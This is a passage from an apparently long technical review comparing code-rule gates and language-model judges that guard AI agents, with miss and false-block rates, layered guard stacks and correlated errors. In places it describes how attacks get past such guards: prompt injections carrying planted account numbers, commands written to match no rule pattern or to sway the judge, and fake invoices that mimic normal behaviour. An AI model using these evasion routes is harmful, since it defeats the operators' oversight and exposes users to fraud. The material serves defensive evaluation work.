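| EMBGuard, reads plan and image | 19.4% | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama Guard, reads plan | 21.7% | 53.0% | 50.7% |
| EMBGuard, reads plan | 31.1% | 45.8% | 44.6% |
| RoboSafe | 91.0% | 11.3% | 5.8% |

EMBGuard is a classifier trained to recognise hazards in the plans of household robots. For the first five guards, the prediction is within about two points of the result. RoboSafe interrupted nearly everything, but it can propose a corrective action and let the robot continue, which may be why the robot completed about twice as many tasks as predicted. RoboSafe was also the best guard against attacks, allowing harm in 5.8% of attacked tasks, compared with 47.7% without a guard.

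These rates count interrupted tasks, so they are not comparable with false-block rates per action.

RoboGuard, which has the robot make a new plan after it finds a violation, lowered the share of attacks that caused harm from 47.7% to 23.9%. The researchers credit the new plans, but they also report that RoboGuard never intervened in 82% of the attacked tasks. Intervening in the other 18% can't explain a drop of about 24 percentage points. The researchers may have counted as interventions only the tasks that RoboGuard finally stopped. Replanning also made safe tasks take 2.8 times as long as they did without a guard.

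AgentSpec and RoboSafe check each action just before the robot performs it, so they may stop the robot partway through its plan, which could leave a pan on a lit stove. Llama Guard and EMBGuard can check the whole plan before the robot moves, which avoids half-finished work but gives them less information about what is happening in the room.

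## Both designs tested on the same tasks

The household robot tests ran code rules and content classifiers on the same tasks. Such direct comparisons are uncommon, and figures for the two designs usually come from separate studies with different agents and different definitions of an error. Three other studies from 2026 tested code rules and model judgement side by side on customer service and office tasks.

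### Compiling a written policy into a gate

Yu and colleagues built NOMOS to turn a company's written policy into a gate without a person writing each rule. It works in four steps:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, five times over. It chooses from a fixed list of conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and names the tools to which the condition applies. People prepare the list in advance, along with the code that evaluates each condition.
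3. Another program checks whether each candidate could work at all, and repairs or discards those that couldn't.
4. The gate receives the rules that a majority of the five attempts produced.

For the airline policy of τ²-bench, the model produced 79 candidates, and the program repaired or discarded 29. Eleven of these applied to every tool. Eight relied on an argument the tool doesn't take. Five required the customer's confirmation before a lookup, so the agent would have needed approval to check a flight's status. The other five depended on something no airline tool could provide, such as a login. Most of the remaining candidates were duplicates, and ten rules reached the gate. In a separate test with these checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules could not have worked.

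The checks test only a rule's form, so a rule with the wrong meaning can pass. For example, the policy bars customers from modifying basic economy flights but lets them change the cabin. One tool makes both kinds of change, and the compiled rule covers every use of that tool, so the rule also blocks valid upgrades.

Another rule requires a new confirmation for each attempt to change the database. In one run, the customer agreed to a booking, the booking tool returned a formatting error, and the agent tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the customer's approval. The agent could have asked for approval again, but it transferred the customer to a human instead.

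### The compiled gate and a model verifier

Yu and colleagues compared this gate with their own version of PolicyGuard, in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each call that changes data and checks the call against a list of requirements drawn from the policy. Both guards are therefore violation gates. The experiment compares code with a model as the checker, but does not compare either with a guard that judges the quality of the work.

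Each condition used the same agent, simulated customer and 50 airline tasks, with five runs per task. The ten rules and the verifier's checklist may cover different clauses, so the conditions may differ in what is checked as well as in what does the checking.

| | No guard | Compiled gate | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single try | 39.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 20.0% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
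| Changes to data allowed | 353 | 116 | 174 |
| Changes to data refused | 0 | 226 | 173 |
| Model calls made by the guard | 0 | 0 | 347 |
| Average time per conversation | 20.1 s | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |

The gate took about three microseconds per decision. The verifier needed a model call for each of its 347 decisions, and conversations took 74% longer with it than with the gate.

The two guards' success rates did not differ significantly on either measure. On a single try, the verifier's rate was 0.4 percentage points lower than the gate's, with a 95% interval from 5.6 points lower to 4.8 points higher. The share of tasks completed in all five runs was 6 points higher with the verifier (19 of 50 tasks, compared with 16), with an interval from 6 points lower to 18 points higher.

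These intervals make a large difference on a single try unlikely, but they don't show that the guards are equally good. For a company that needs the agent to succeed every time, the data fit both a verifier that does so on three fewer of the 50 tasks and one that does so on nine more. To show that the guards are equivalent, the researchers would have to choose a margin in advance, such as 3 points, and get an interval that lies inside it. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many tasks. Running the same 50 tasks more often would help less, because some of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set.

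Guards with similar success rates can also make different errors. The verifier allowed 58 more changes than the gate, and these may have been violations or valid changes that the gate would have wrongly blocked. Yu and colleagues replayed the unguarded and gated runs against a separate set of hand-written rules. Without a guard, 66.3% of the agents' changes broke a rule, compared with 2.6% with the gate. If one confirmation can cover several changes, the rate without a guard falls to 36.8%. They don't report a rate for the verifier, so it is unknown how many violations it missed.

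Yu and colleagues checked whether some of the gate's refusals were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 43 calls that the gate would have refused in successful unguarded runs, and they compared the model's objections with the records. At least four of the refusals were wrong, all on cabin changes. Another 18 were wrong only if one "yes" from the customer covers several changes. They did not review the verifier's 173 refusals in this way.

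The verifier's result also depends on the model behind it. With a model running on local hardware, the agent solved 16% of tasks in all five runs, half the share it solved with the gate, and the difference was significant. A company that can't send its customers' conversations to an outside provider therefore has a stronger reason to choose the gate.

The airline tasks suit a guard that refuses often. When Llama-3.3-70B played both the agent and the customer, the same ten rules raised success on a single try from 22.8% to 46.8%. With the rules, the agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs, so at least 89 of its 117 successes came from runs in which it changed nothing. In retail, where Yu and colleagues did not test the verifier, success was about the same with the gate (50.2%) as without it (52.4%).

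### Rules that a model writes for each task

A model can also write new rules for every request and leave code to enforce them. Progent works this way, and Yu and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the agent they had used for NOMOS:

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
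| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent involved two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. Progent derives its rules from the request, so it had no account number to restrict payments to. The compiled rule allows payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. It stopped these attacks, but in one of the two tasks it also blocked payment of the real bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill.

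There were only 16 banking tasks, so the difference between the two guards when there was no attack could be due to chance. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for banking and revised it after seeing how it affected harmless tasks, which favours NOMOS. The figure of zero also excludes the redirected payments to known payees, which occurred in 8 of the 288 attacked runs.

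A similar rule reduced task success far more in AgentDojo's Slack environment. Without attacks, task success fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, while the rate of successful attacks fell from 70.5% to zero. Users there often ask the agent to act on something it has to find first, such as an article that a colleague posted. The rule allows only targets that the user named, so it blocks the colleague's link as well as an attacker's. A judge that reads the request might distinguish them, but Yu and colleagues did not run their verifier on these tasks.

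### Two judges backed by the same rules

In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested model judgement on tasks from all four AgentDojo environments, including Slack. Jev-Guard is a 2-billion-parameter classifier modelled on Jev, the decision model that did well in Beno's tests. It scores "allow", "ask" and "block" for each proposed action. The researchers compared it with a general language model, deepseek-flash, which also served as the agent.

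The two judges received the same policy, tools, tasks and attacks. Rules written in code on the agent's permitted scope backed both judges and took precedence over them. A third arm had no guard, and a fourth had only the scope rules. Each arm ran each of the 64 normal tasks and 64 attacked tasks once.

| | Jev-Guard with rules | General judge with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tasks completed | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 57 of 64 (89.1%) |
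| Actions denied in normal tasks | 25, in ten tasks | 3, in three tasks |
| Review time per normal task | 1.33 s | 4.80 s |
| Successful attacks | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

All the attacks also failed when there was no guard, so the last row provides no evidence about which judge is safer. The agent may have resisted because it could see the policy and its permitted scope in every arm, and because the attacks were fixed texts that did not adapt to it. A further check of 48 of the attacked tasks found no partial violations, such as a transfer to the wrong account, but a true rate of up to 7.4% is compatible with that result.

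Hu and colleagues don't claim that the agent reliably completes more tasks with the general judge, because the intervals for the two completion rates overlap. Both judges were tested on the same 64 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would have been more sensitive. The speed difference matters less over a whole task than over the reviews alone. The 48 normal tasks completed in every condition took an average of 7.6 seconds each with Jev-Guard and 10.6 seconds with the general judge.

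Hu and colleagues don't call Jev-Guard's 25 denials in normal tasks false blocks, because they know that each task is harmless as a whole but nobody labelled the individual actions. An agent asked to pay a 60-dollar bill might propose paying 600 dollars, and a guard would be right to deny that even though the task is harmless.

Some of the denials look wrong. In one banking task, the agent proposed to read the account balance. Jev-Guard scored "allow" highest, at 0.48, with "block" at 0.28 and "ask" at 0.24. Because "allow" fell short of the required 0.55, the system treated the result as "ask". No person was there to answer, so the action did not go ahead. Hu and colleagues did not tune the threshold on these tasks, and a lower one might have let Jev-Guard complete as many tasks as the general judge. The result is therefore more a comparison of the two guards at particular settings than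 of the underlying models.

### What the rules-only arm adds

Comparing each judge with the rules-only arm should show what judgement adds, since both judges ran on top of the same rules, but Hu and colleagues don't report how many of the 64 normal tasks the agent completed in that arm. If "every condition" includes it, the agent completed at least 48 with the rules alone. That minimum is too imprecise to show whether the judges made the agent complete fewer tasks.

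They do report all four arms for a smaller test, on invented office workflows with 24 authorised and 24 unauthorised requests. The agent completed 20 of the authorised requests with no guard, 20 with the rules alone, 22 with Jev-Guard and the rules, and 20 with the general judge. It carried out no unauthorised request in any arm, so a judge had no violations to prevent and almost no opportunity to improve on the rules. The two extra completions with Jev-Guard could easily be chance, so the test offers no evidence that judgement adds anything to the rules.

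### Following a change to a rule

Code rules and model judgement also differ in what happens when an operator changes the policy. Separately from deciding whether to allow or stop an action, Jev-Guard can review actions under written policies that operators can edit. Hu and colleagues edited five kinds of rule and tested the model on 30 actions whose correct verdict changed as a result.

The model correctly chose between "compliant" and "violation" both before and after the edit in 21 of the 30 cases. In all six cases where the limit for keeping data dropped from 90 days to 30, it still classed a request to keep data for 90 days as compliant. Its separate "safe" or "unsafe" verdict changed correctly with the rule in all 30 cases, but it wrongly called six requests to keep data for 14 days unsafe, although both versions of the rule allowed them.

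A code rule that compares the number of days with the limit would have got all of these right once someone updated the limit. This advantage applies only to policies that can be written as such a comparison.

### Three ways to score the same runs

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, held even more fixed by applying different scorers to the same finished runs. The 2,160 runs covered 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. Because the runs were already over, no scorer could block an action or change what the agent did next. The scorers worked as follows:

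- *Benchmark scoring* is τ²-bench's own scoring against known answers.
- A *model judge* reads the conversation and the tool calls. Im tested it with and without the policy.
- A *rule check* looks at the point of commitment, when a change reaches the database. It compares whether the task called for any change with whether one occurred.

GPT-4.1-mini, the main judge, gave the same verdict as the benchmark on only 56.2% of runs, while the rule check agreed with the benchmark on 76.1%. The judge was consistently lenient and passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed. Its verdicts on two readings of the same run agreed 98.2% of the time, so inconsistency doesn't explain its low agreement with the benchmark.

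To find out which scorers were right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 runs without seeing any scorer's verdict, then settled their disagreements. In 53 runs they judged the agent's decision about changing data to be wrong, and 55 runs were correct in every respect. The 53 include 11 forbidden changes, in which the agent altered the database when it should have refused. The judges in this table read the full conversation:

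| Scorer | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | All wrong decisions passed (of 53) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Rule check | 0 | 29 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 47 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 39 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 19 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 2 | 40 |

The rule check's perfect score on forbidden changes follows from how I defined them. A run counted among the 11 only if the reviewers found the decision wrong and the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, and the check tests for such changes. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test. The check missed 29 of them, and in 25 of those the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The strongest judge caught more wrong decisions than the check but also failed more correct runs. With the policy in its prompt, it caught nearly all the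 wrong decisions and failed most of the correct runs.

The rule check takes little work because it can read from the benchmark whether each task calls for a change. For a cancellation, this depends on whether the customer is entitled to one. Im suggests that a company could specify the expected outcome for each type of request, but that wouldn't be enough for cancellations, since only some are allowed. The company would also need code that examines the fare and booking time, as the cancellation check by Reddy and colleagues does.

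No scorer was much use for deciding whether the agent had complied with the policy. Benchmark scoring, the rule check and the main judge (with or without the policy) agreed with the human labels on 60% to 67% of runs, after weighting the sample to represent all runs. Labeling every run compliant would have matched the human labels on 69%. The two reviewers agreed with each other on only 74% of the sample, even after clarifying the criterion.

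### Why Im's gates had no significant effect

Three quarters of the runs had gates, which used a language model rather than code rules. Before each change to the database, GPT-4.1-mini read the policy and a digest of the conversation, then accepted or rejected the agent's proposal. Agents made forbidden changes in 60 of 540 runs without a gate and, calculating from Im's paired counts, in 54 runs with the strictest gate. Im tested each combination of domain and agent model separately and found no significant differences.

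Two of the three gate settings could not stop a change. One only recorded the objection, and the other had the agent retry up to twice, then let the last version through. The strictest setting could end the run, but did so only 15 times.

The digest also left out facts that the verifier needed. It contained the latest 20 messages, cut to 800 characters each, and shrank to eight messages if the total was too long. In one retail run, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, so the verifier never saw it. The verifier rejected a valid change to the order five times, and the run ended. In another run, the customer had proved their identity early in the conversation, in messages the digest no longer included. After three rejections, the agent gave up on a valid cancellation and return.

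Such cuts affected retail more, because 59% of its tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% in airline. The gate also had little to prevent in retail, where there were only two forbidden changes in 240 ungated runs. With GPT-4.1 as the retail agent, the strictest gate caused 17 wrong decisions about whether to change data and corrected four. This loss was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Im found the missing facts by tracing individual runs but did not repeat the experiment with a repaired digest, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the overall result.

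A code gate can avoid this failure by reading the order's status directly from the database, but it can still cause agents to fail retail tasks if its rules are too strict, as LeanGuard's may have been. A model verifier can read the whole conversation instead of a digest. Yu and colleagues tested one that did, and agents did about as well with it as with the compiled gate.

### The comparisons side by side

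A blank cell means the study did not measure or report the figure, or the figure doesn't apply. Im's scorers could not block anything, so their errors on correct runs are false alarms. Units differ between studies, so only rows from the same test are comparable.

| Test | Guard or scorer | Misses | False blocks or false alarms | Task success | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, airline | None | 234 of 353 changes broke a rule | | 39.2% | 20.1 s per conversation |
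| | Compiled gate | 3 of 116 changes broke a rule | At least 4 of 43 reviewed refusals | 47.6% | 21.3 s, no model calls |
| | Model verifier | | | 47.2% | 37.1 s, 347 model calls in 250 runs |
| Jev-Guard, AgentDojo | None | No attack succeeded | | | |
| | Scope rules only | | | | |
| | Jev-Guard with rules | No attack succeeded | | 51 of 64 | 1.33 s of review per task |
| | General judge with rules | No attack succeeded | | 57 of 64 | 4.80 s of review per task |
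| Jev-Guard, office workflows | None | 0 of 24 | | 20 of 24 | |
| | Scope rules only | 0 of 24 | | 20 of 24 | |
| | Jev-Guard with rules | 0 of 24 | | 22 of 24 | |
| | General judge with rules | 0 of 24 | | 20 of 24 | |
| Im, finished runs | Rule check | 29 of 53 | 2 of 55 | | No model calls |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 47 of 53 | 1 of 55 | | About 0.3 cents per run |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 of 53 | 11 of 55 | | About 3 cents per run |
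| Im, live gates | None | 60 forbidden changes in 540 runs | | | |
| | Model verifier, strictest setting | 54 forbidden changes in 540 runs | | | |

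## Whether combining the two designs reduces misses

An operator can send each tool call through both a violation gate and a content judge, and execute the call only if both allow it. How much the second guard helps depends largely on whether it misses the same actions as the first. Hu and colleagues combined scope rules with their judges, but no attack succeeded even without a guard, so there were no misses to reduce. Other studies have tested combinations on actions that guards often miss.

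### Why misses might multiply

A violation gets past such a stack of guards only if every guard misses it. Suppose a gate and a judge each miss 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, the judge also misses 10% of the violations that the gate lets through, so only 1% get past both. With miss rates β₁ and β₂, the stack's miss rate is

β₁ × β₂

False blocks add up instead, because either guard can stop an acceptable action. With independent errors and false-block rates α₁ and α₂, the stack's false-block rate is

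α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂

If the gate blocks 2% of acceptable actions and the judge blocks 3%, the stack blocks 4.9%.

Guards often make the same mistakes, though. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to answer harmful requests. They give the exact miss rate for two guards that read the same input:

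β₁β₂ + ρ√(β₁(1 − β₁)β₂(1 − β₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two guards' misses. If each guard misses 10% of violations, the stack misses 1% when the misses are independent and 4.6% when ρ is 0.4. At that correlation, the second guard still catches more than half of the violations the first misses, compared with nine tenths under independence. Overlap in false blocks is an advantage, because the second guard does no further harm by blocking an action the first has already blocked.

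### Rules and judges on the same dangerous actions

Yang tested the multiplication argument with the 174 text patterns from *AgentTrust* and four general-purpose chat models as judges. Each guard saw only the proposed action, without the conversation that led to it. These are the results for two pairs on the 560 actions that a guard should block, counting an escalation to a person as a catch:

| Pair | Missed by each guard alone | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
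|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Opus caught 68 of the 75 dangerous actions that the rules missed, but only 30 of the 59 that Haiku, the other judge, missed. Its miss rate was 9% on the first group, which is close to its overall miss rate, and 49% on the second.

Yang doesn't report false-alarm rates for whole stacks, but the counts give the rate for one pair. On 246 acceptable actions, the rules and a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, each raised 17 false alarms, and both flagged six of the same actions. An operator using both would get false alarms on 28 actions (11.4%), compared with 6.9% for either guard alone. If the two guards' errors were independent, the expected number would be about 33.

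Rates measured separately can also underestimate the combined rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from individual tests that their seven safeguards would together refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but the combination refused 83%. Some of those safeguards alter the prompt or the model's instructions, so they can interact in ways that separate tests don't capture. A gate and a judge that only read an action don't interact this way.

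### Counting equivalent independent layers

Yang summarises each stack as a number of equivalent independent layers. This is the number of independent guards, all with the same miss rate, that would let through as many dangerous actions as the real stack does. For a stack of two, the shared miss rate *g* is the geometric mean of the guards' own rates, √(β₁β₂). If *P* is the share of dangerous actions that every guard misses, the number of layers is

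*n* = ln *P* ÷ ln *g*

For the rules and Opus, *g* is 0.1188 and *P* is 0.0125, so *n* is 2.06. For Haiku and Opus, *g* is 0.1054 and *P* is 0.0518, so *n* is 1.32. By this measure, combining the rules with a judge is equivalent to using about two independent guards, while adding a second judge to the first is equivalent to adding about a third of an independent guard.

The value is lowest when the more accurate guard misses only actions that the other also misses. This minimum is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus and 1.06 for the rules and Opus. The minimum is higher when the guards' miss rates are further apart, so a value of 1.7 can indicate near-total overlap in one stack and mostly separate errors in another.

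The count also doesn't measure how safe a stack is. Two independent guards that each miss 80% of violations would count as two full layers and together still let through 64% of them.

The same pattern held for the other pairs. With escalations counted as misses, combining the rules with any one of the four judges gave 1.86 to 2.09 layers, while combining any two judges gave 1.22 to 1.44. All four judges together gave only 1.65. Using judges from different companies made little difference, since pairs that included the DeepSeek judge gave 1.26 to 1.34.

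Model judges show similar overlap on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. By a different measure, their votes carried as much information as 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of main-test items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The two counts are not interchangeable, because Kohli's panel decided by majority, while a single guard in a stack can stop an action.

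### Why judges miss the same actions

Two judges may miss the same actions because they share a blind spot or because some actions are hard for any judge to recognise. Yang tried to separate these explanations by using the other guards' errors to measure how difficult each action was. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess overlap between judges, depending on which guards Yang used to measure it and how Yang counted escalations. The rest could come from shared blind spots or from difficulty that the measure did not capture.

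Two judges were less likely to miss the same action when the command was encoded or otherwise hidden, so disguised commands did not explain the overlap in their misses. However, very few disguised commands got past both judges.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked an unprotected model twice with the same method and recorded which harmful requests succeeded each time. The two sets of results correlated at 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Safeguards can therefore appear to fail together because the attack works more easily on some requests than on others.

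If the misses occur mainly because the cases are hard, replacing one judge with another will help less than giving the judge information that makes those cases easier, such as Caper's report of what a command did.

### A better guard can add nothing to the stack

Measuring a guard's errors in isolation, the usual way to choose one, doesn't show how much it adds to the guards already in place. For each possible set of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but a fourth guard, either the rules or the remaining judge, caught. With escalations counted as misses, the rules caught 17 to 28 of these actions, and the remaining judge caught 0 to 13.

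Yang then added a set of rules for cloud systems, which lowered the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The new rules caught no additional action that any set of three judges had missed. Almost all of their effect was on cloud actions, where all four judges had already caught every dangerous action the new rules detected. A company that measured only the rules would have seen a clear improvement, but the stack would have let through the same actions.

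### Limits of the result

The rules had an advantage on most of the test actions because developers had tuned them on one of the three sets and added missing rules after seeing cases from another. The rules missed only about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of those two sets. The third set covered cloud systems and similar infrastructure, which the default rules don't target, and there the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions (52.9%). Even if their errors are independent of the judge's, rules with that miss rate would let through about half of the dangerous actions the judge misses.

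The advantage of combining rules with a judge also shrank on the cloud set. With escalations counted as misses, stacks of rules and a judge were significantly better than stacks of two judges in only 1 of 12 comparisons there, compared with all 12 on the 630 actions in the second set.

On 558 risky shell scripts from another team, the rules missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407. The overlap between the rules' errors and each judge's was about midway between none and total. This was much more than in the main test, but still less than the overlap between two judges' errors.

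The main result is also less certain than its close match with the prediction suggests. With only seven shared misses, the 95% interval for the stack's miss rate is about 0.5% to 2.6%. Before the final data collection, Yang decided to treat errors as independent only if knowing that the rules had missed an action changed the odds of a miss by the judge by less than a factor of two. None of the four pairs met this standard. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the interval for this factor ran from 0.31 to 10.02. Yang found no correlation between the rules' errors and the judges' errors but did not establish that they are independent.

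No attacker adapted to the guards either. Someone who knows the text patterns can write a command that matches none of them and can also include text meant to influence the judge. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the strongest safeguard was a trained classifier that let 3% of attacks through. A different attack method got 19% of its attacks past the same classifier with a thirtieth of the search effort.

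### What happens when escalation counts as a catch

The judge that escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than any other guard, was GPT-5.5. Five of Yang's conclusions depend on whether those escalations count as catches or misses:

| Measure | Escalation is a catch | Escalation is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate alone | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation between its misses and another judge's | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
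| Equivalent layers when paired with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Actions it catches that the other three judges all miss | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Yang calls all five changes reversals, although some conclusions only became stronger or weaker. The change in the first row matters most to someone choosing a single judge. GPT-5.5 appears far more accurate than Opus if an escalation counts as a catch, but the two are nearly equal (9.8% and 10.9%) if it counts as a miss.

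For a company with human reviewers, the miss rate lies between the two columns, because reviewers also approve some dangerous actions. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the most helpful display approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. If a company's reviewers approved unsafe actions at that rate, about 11 of the 47 escalated actions would go ahead, and the combined miss rate for GPT-5.5 and the reviewers would be about 3.5%.

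### The same judge in another version

A judge's error rates can also change when its provider changes the model. Yang ran the Claude Sonnet judge on the same actions three times:

| Run | Misses, of 560 | False alarms, of 379 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 (17.0%) | 4 (1.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, version confirmed on every call | 21 (3.8%) | 76 (20.1%) |
| Earlier run, recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 (6.8%) | 6 (1.6%) |

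The difference between the first two rows looks like the effect of a new version, and Yang attributes most of the change in misses to it. But the version alone can't explain the false alarms, because the third row shows only 6 in the earlier run, which was recorded as using the same version. The instructions and the way the actions reached the model also differed between runs. An operator who relies on a provider's model may therefore need to measure both error rates again after changing the model, the prompt or the surrounding software.

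Providers can also change the model without the operator noticing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign of the switch was the model name logged with each call.

The overlap between guards varied less than their individual error rates. When escalations were counted as misses in the run with confirmed versions, the rules and one judge together were equivalent to between 1.88 and 2.18 layers, and two judges were equivalent to between 1.20 and 1.37.

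### Sending only unclear cases to a judge

Running a judge on every call can be slow and expensive. An operator can skip the judge for calls that the gate blocks, since the stack would stop those anyway. But if the operator also skips it for calls that the gate allows, nothing catches the gate's misses. *AgentTrust* normally consults its judge only when the rules return a warning or a request for review, so a dangerous action that matches no rule never reaches the judge. The 1.3% miss rate in Yang's test requires a judge that reads everything the rules allow.

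Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe a guard against prompt injection that also sends only unclear cases to a judge. It checks each action in up to three layers:

1. A small classifier, trained on earlier runs, estimates the probability that an injection caused the call. It uses 17 features, such as the share of arguments that came from untrusted sources. It allows the call below a probability of 0.33, blocks it from 0.66 upward, and passes the rest on.
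2. A lookup compares sensitive arguments, such as account numbers, with values from earlier harmless runs. It allows the call if those values are known or it can trace them to a trusted source, and passes on the rest.
3. A language model reads the user's request, the call and excerpts from the untrusted sources, then allows or blocks the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the account number is new. The classifier finds that the number came from an untrusted file, and the lookup has no match for it, so the call goes to the judge. The judge should allow the payment if the number is part of an ordinary bill, and block it if the number comes from a planted instruction such as "use this account instead".

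The classifier estimates whether the user authorised a call, so it is a fast content judge, while the lookup is closer to a violation gate. Sequeira and colleagues also built a version in which structural rules replace the classifier. They tested both on recordings from seven simulated agents, with 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 successful attacks:

| Guard | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked | Decisions made by the judge | Added time per run |
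|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three layers, with the classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% | 3.1% | 0.073 s |
| All three layers, with structural rules | 89.3% | 95.3% | 31.0% | 0.74 s |
| Classifier and lookup only | 93.7% | 96.3% | None | Under 0.01 s |
| Judge alone, tuned prompt | 98.0% | 95.4% | All | 2.40 s |
| Judge alone, untuned prompt | 78.5% | 84.3% | All | Not reported |

The table's percentages of runs are averages over the seven agents. Sequeira and colleagues give 82.0% and 75.5% for the untuned judge, but those figures come from pooling all the runs, so the table averages their results for each agent. The row for the classifier and lookup counts only the runs those two could settle.

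The full guard was no more accurate overall than the judge with the tuned prompt. It missed fewer attacks (3.2% versus 4.6%) but stopped more harmless runs (3.6% versus 2.0%). Its clearest advantage is that it added only about a thirtieth as much time. It also depends less on the wording of the judge's prompt, though the untuned prompt is a weak comparison because it included an instruction not to be "too paranoid".

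The layers' miss rates don't multiply in this design because a single layer makes the final decision on each action. If the judge had also checked everything the first two layers allowed, and the layers' errors were independent, only about 0.2% of attacks would have got through. But the guards would then have stopped about 8% of harmless runs. Auto mode's second stage, by contrast, rechecks only the calls the first stage would block.

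The share of decisions that reach the judge also depends on what the agent does. It was 1.0% for the banking agent but 15.0% for the shopping agent, which often acts on values it finds in product listings. The guard blocked a smaller share of attacks on the shopping agent (90.3%) than on any other agent.

The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar requests. On runs of the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a similar benchmark, the guard blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. Users in those tasks often leave every detail to a file or web page, so legitimate calls look like injections to a classifier trained on more specific requests. The judge can't correct this mistake once the classifier has blocked the call. The version with structural rules allowed 79.1% of harmless runs and blocked 95.0% of attacks.

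Sequeira and colleagues report a higher headline result for these benchmarks, with 95.1% of harmless runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked, but it comes from structural rules tested on the same runs they were fitted to. On held-out runs, the figures were 87.1% and 93.2%.

An attacker could also try to imitate normal behaviour. A fake invoice that contains the attacker's account number and no suspicious instruction may pass the judge. The classifier relies partly on the agent's own reports of where each value came from. An injection could influence those reports, although the guard checks some of them against the source text. All the tests replayed recorded runs, so they don't show whether an agent would finish its task after a block or try the attack another way.
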